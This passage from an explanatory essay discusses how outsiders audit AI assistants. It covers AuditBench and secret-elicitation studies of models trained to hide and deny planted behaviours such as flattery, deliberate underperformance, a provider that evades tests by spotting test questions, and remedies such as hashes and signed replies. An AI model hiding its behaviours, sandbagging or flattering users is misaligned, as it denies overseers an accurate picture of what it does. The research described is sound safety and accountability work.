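Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play the game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agents tended to fixate on their early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and the data search were key to winning, which supports the idea that access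 made the difference for the human teams. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

### What conversation alone can find

Later benchmarks complicate this picture. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, answered personal questions as if the user were a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Methods that looked inside the models helped, but a method that used only text gave the best results in every setting. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue.

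In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias against AI regulation, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
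|---|---|
| Chat and a system prompt of its own | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus internal changes meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many reply openings written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many invented user messages sampled from the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

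The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, which is strong evidence that outsiders can sometimes find hidden behaviour. But users of a chat app can't write the start of the assistant's reply or send text outside the chat format. Their access is closest to that in the first row, and even there the agent could set the system prompt.

The scoring behind the 35.5% was also lenient, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be correct. But Haiku is a small model and had a limited budget, so a better investigator might find more by conversation alone.

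Conversation worked well for finding behaviours that appear in ordinary replies. The agent reliably identified flattery and self-promotion, but it rarely noticed a model that praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally. In a related experiment, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often models mentioned their planted bias and how well an auditor limited to prompts could identify it. Such auditors seem to do best when the model mentions its bias. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier game by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors without internal access could not identify deliberately underperforming models.

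The success rate also depended on how the model was trained. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI knows which type Claude or ChatGPT resembles more. Planted habits may also be easier to find than accidental ones.

These benchmarks measure whether an auditor can discover what a model does. Someone puzzled by Claude's bedtime advice already knows that and wants to know why it happens. In AuditBench, an agent that reported a model's bias against AI regulation succeeded even if it had no idea how the model had acquired it. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with documents that described the behaviour. Both methods worked, so an auditor may learn little about the training from the behaviour alone.

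*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends tests of inputs and outputs on the grounds that they show how a system would behave in practice, whatever is inside it. This helps someone judge whether an assistant is safe to use, but it doesn't help much with finding the causes of its behaviour. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such tests are not enough. The two positions are compatible because the first paper treats these tests as the minimum an audit needs and leaves open when auditors need more.

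Some better methods also depend on what the developer's API returns. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) used the probabilities a model gives each possible next token to find rare behaviours more efficiently than a standard auditing program in 30 of 32 settings. Anthropic's API did not supply these probabilities in March 2025, and OpenAI's supplied only the top 20, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

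With careful comparisons, an outsider can often tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the product around it, but can seldom identify the reward, dataset or unpublished instruction responsible. OpenAI could connect the goblins with the Nerdy personality's reward only because it had the reward scores.

Access doesn't guarantee an answer either. Anthropic's engineers could inspect Claude Code's source code and prompts, but at first they couldn't reproduce one of its faults. Skapars and Manino point out that users routinely encounter behaviours that nobody saw in testing, because a deployed model has far more conversations than any test can simulate. Sometimes the developer doesn't know the cause of a behaviour because it hasn't yet noticed the behaviour.

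### Checking whether a document is true

Even when a document names a cause, the reader has to trust the company that wrote it. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined what several AI companies publish about their models and found no documented way for an outsider to confirm that the model behind an API is the one described in the system card. A company may return a dated model name with each reply, but nothing public connects that name to the weights, system prompt or safety classifiers in use. Anthropic came closest by stating that it had tested the final released version of Opus 4.7. Other companies mostly named a family of models, which can change over time.

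Readers can check a published prompt line by line. If Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl when asked for a blue hedgehog, the published line with that example is almost certainly in its input. A reader could become confident about twenty lines this way and still not know whether the input contained another that Anthropic hadn't published, because she wouldn't know what to test for.

A dishonest provider could defeat many such checks. Cai and colleagues describe a scenario in which the provider recognises likely test questions, answers those with the genuine model, and uses a cheaper one for everyone else. Small changes are hard to detect even when the provider doesn't try to evade tests. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models' replies from those of compressed versions, accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, no better than chance. *FlashProve-Next* (2026)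 adds that visible text can't reveal a cheaper system prompt or a reduced reasoning budget if the change affects only a small share of requests.

An honest postmortem can still be incomplete. OpenAI's second account of the flattery in GPT-4o, for example, added several possible causes to the first. Suppose a company finds three faults, fixes them and sees complaints fall by 80%. The remaining complaints may be ordinary grumbling, or they may come from another fault. Users can check their own saved sessions to see whether the symptoms ended on the dates the postmortem gives. A mismatch is evidence of another cause, but even if the dates match, the company may have missed a fault that affected only other people.

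### Proposed remedies

Several proposals would give users more than a company's word. The simplest uses a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. *Safety cases we can check together* proposes that every deployed version of a model include a hash in its name. It also proposes that developers record the tests for system cards on secure hardware and deposit an identical copy of the model for later inspection.

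Even if Anthropic kept its hidden prompt blocks secret, publishing a hash of each one every day would help users trace changes in behaviour. A user who noticed a new habit in the assistant on 4 March could see that the memory block had changed on 3 March and the others hadn't. She wouldn't learn what the new text was, but she would know which block to investigate and ask about.

A hash doesn't prove that the company is running the file, so other proposals add checks. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and keeps a small record of each computation, about 1 KB per token. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests, so the provider can't give her special treatment. Once she has the replies, she identifies herself and demands proof for some of them. *FlashProve-Next* aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer, while the weights, hidden prompts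 and reasoning stay private.

*AEX* (2026) proposes digital signatures that tie each reply to the request that produced it. A signature could settle a dispute about what an assistant wrote, but it would not show why the assistant wrote it. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify which program is running inside them. These offer stronger guarantees than tests on text, but only if the provider adopts them.

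GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers regularly report how well their models follow their published specifications and describe how they prevent unauthorised changes to prompts. Such a description from xAI would have been useful in May 2025. Outside auditors already test some models before release, but they generally get access only to the models' inputs and outputs, according to Cywiński and colleagues.

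| Remedy | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Published hashes of weights and prompts | That a file changed, and when | What changed, and whether the file is in use |
| Signed replies | That the provider sent this reply to this request | What hidden text the model received |
| Secure hardware or mathematical proofs | That the declared model or program produced the reply | Why training gave the model its habits |
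| Auditors with access to training data | Which data or rewards are likely causes | Whether the public can check the auditors' findings |

*Silent Updates* found no company with a working version of the technical remedies. xAI's dated record of prompt changes on GitHub comes closest to a public log, but it shows only what xAI chose to post, and outsiders cannot confirm that the live product uses those files.

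### Arguments over publishing more

People who want fuller publication often begin with accountability. Neumann and colleagues argue that a system prompt contains its author's judgements about values, and that people who can't read the prompt can't assess whose values the assistant reflects. They cite Claude's published prompts, which at one time permitted creative writing with sexual or violent themes within certain limits and months later ruled out graphic versions altogether. Because Anthropic had published both texts, writers could see that the company had made a decision and could object to it. Without the published texts, writers might have mistaken the refusals for a quirk of the model.

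Publishing an assistant's instructions also helps people use it sensibly. Suppose a teacher finds that an app gives only brief summaries of novels and concludes that the model was trained on little fiction. If she could see an instruction to keep summaries under 100 words, she would ask for a longer one or use another product.

Researchers worry about whether anyone can repeat their work. A scientist who tested "Claude" in March may get different results in April because a hidden instruction changed. Cai and colleagues warn that undisclosed substitutions can invalidate research done through an API. The problem affects much published work. *AEX* mentions 17 unofficial services that appeared in 187 papers.

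The first argument for secrecy is that publishing an assistant's instructions could help people misuse it. Neumann and colleagues list reasons a developer might give, including protecting against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and preventing users from finding ways round safety rules. This concern is strongest for a few passages, such as those on weapons or malware, and much weaker for an instruction about bullet points. Anthropic has published most of its core rules since 2024, which suggests that it considers the risk of publishing them manageable.

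Developers also want to protect methods that competitors could copy. A rival could quickly copy a prompt that may have taken months of testing, but would still lack the model it was written for. The argument is more convincing for training data and reward signals, which cost far more to produce and would help a competitor build a similar model. Training data can also contain personal information, so publishing it in full could harm people who have nothing to do with the company.

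Prompts change often. xAI edited one Grok prompt at least three times in one week of July 2025. Puzzled users want to know about such sudden changes, and software can automatically publish each version with its date, which addresses the worry a developer may have that published versions will soon be out of date. The worry is more justified for experiments, since a company that tries ten versions on small groups of users would have to explain which group each person was in.

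Finally, readers may misunderstand a published prompt. They may take a ban as an admission of a fault, or blame a line that has no effect. Such mistakes do happen, but users who can't read a prompt also form mistaken theories about it, such as the idea that Claude sends people to bed to save electricity. A developer could reduce misreadings by adding a sentence on why each unusual line is there, as Anthropic already does for its ban on the word "genuinely".

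Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* calls for public safety frameworks and system cards, with reasonable redactions. Anthropic's detailed proposal would let companies withhold trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything whose disclosure would seriously endanger public safety or the model's security, provided they briefly identify and justify each omission. If a company applied the same rule to its published prompts, readers could see where each missing block belongs and why it is absent. This would take little effort and would spare users from searching the published text for something that isn't there.

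The arguments favour publishing prompts with a few marked omissions, and giving selected researchers access to training data and rewards. These researchers could trace a habit and publish the result without releasing the data.

### What the law requires

Neumann and colleagues mention that some jurisdictions already require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance. These rules mostly benefit regulators and government buyers, and ordinary users rarely get to see the prompts.

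Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, and give certain information to businesses that build on their models. The Act doesn't require them to publish system prompts. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies it asks developers of the most advanced models to include the system prompt in a report to the EU's AI Office, so officials may be able to read instructions that users can't.

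Two California laws took effect in January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their training datasets and to update it after substantial changes, including changes from fine-tuning. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new model, and the largest of them to publish a safety framework too. SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, so it doesn't require developers to explain quirks such as frequent mentions of goblins.

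In the United States, a presidential order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Procurement guidance from December 2025 directs agencies to write these requirements into contracts. A vendor can show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations to the agency, but need not make them public. The disclosures may also describe a government version of the product with its own instructions.

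Even full compliance with the rules on training data would rarely solve a case like those above. About 250 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training examples, or less than 0.03%, taught it to deny true statements about inventors. A summary that lists datasets and their general contents would not cover those examples or how a reward signal scored playful replies.

Companies have not voluntarily disclosed enough to make up for these limits. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score AI companies out of 100, reported in December 2025 that the average had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies were especially secretive about training data, which an outsider would need to trace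 a trained habit. xAI scored this low even though it is one of the few companies that publish their assistants' prompts, so a company can let people read its assistant's instructions and still disclose very little about how it made the model.
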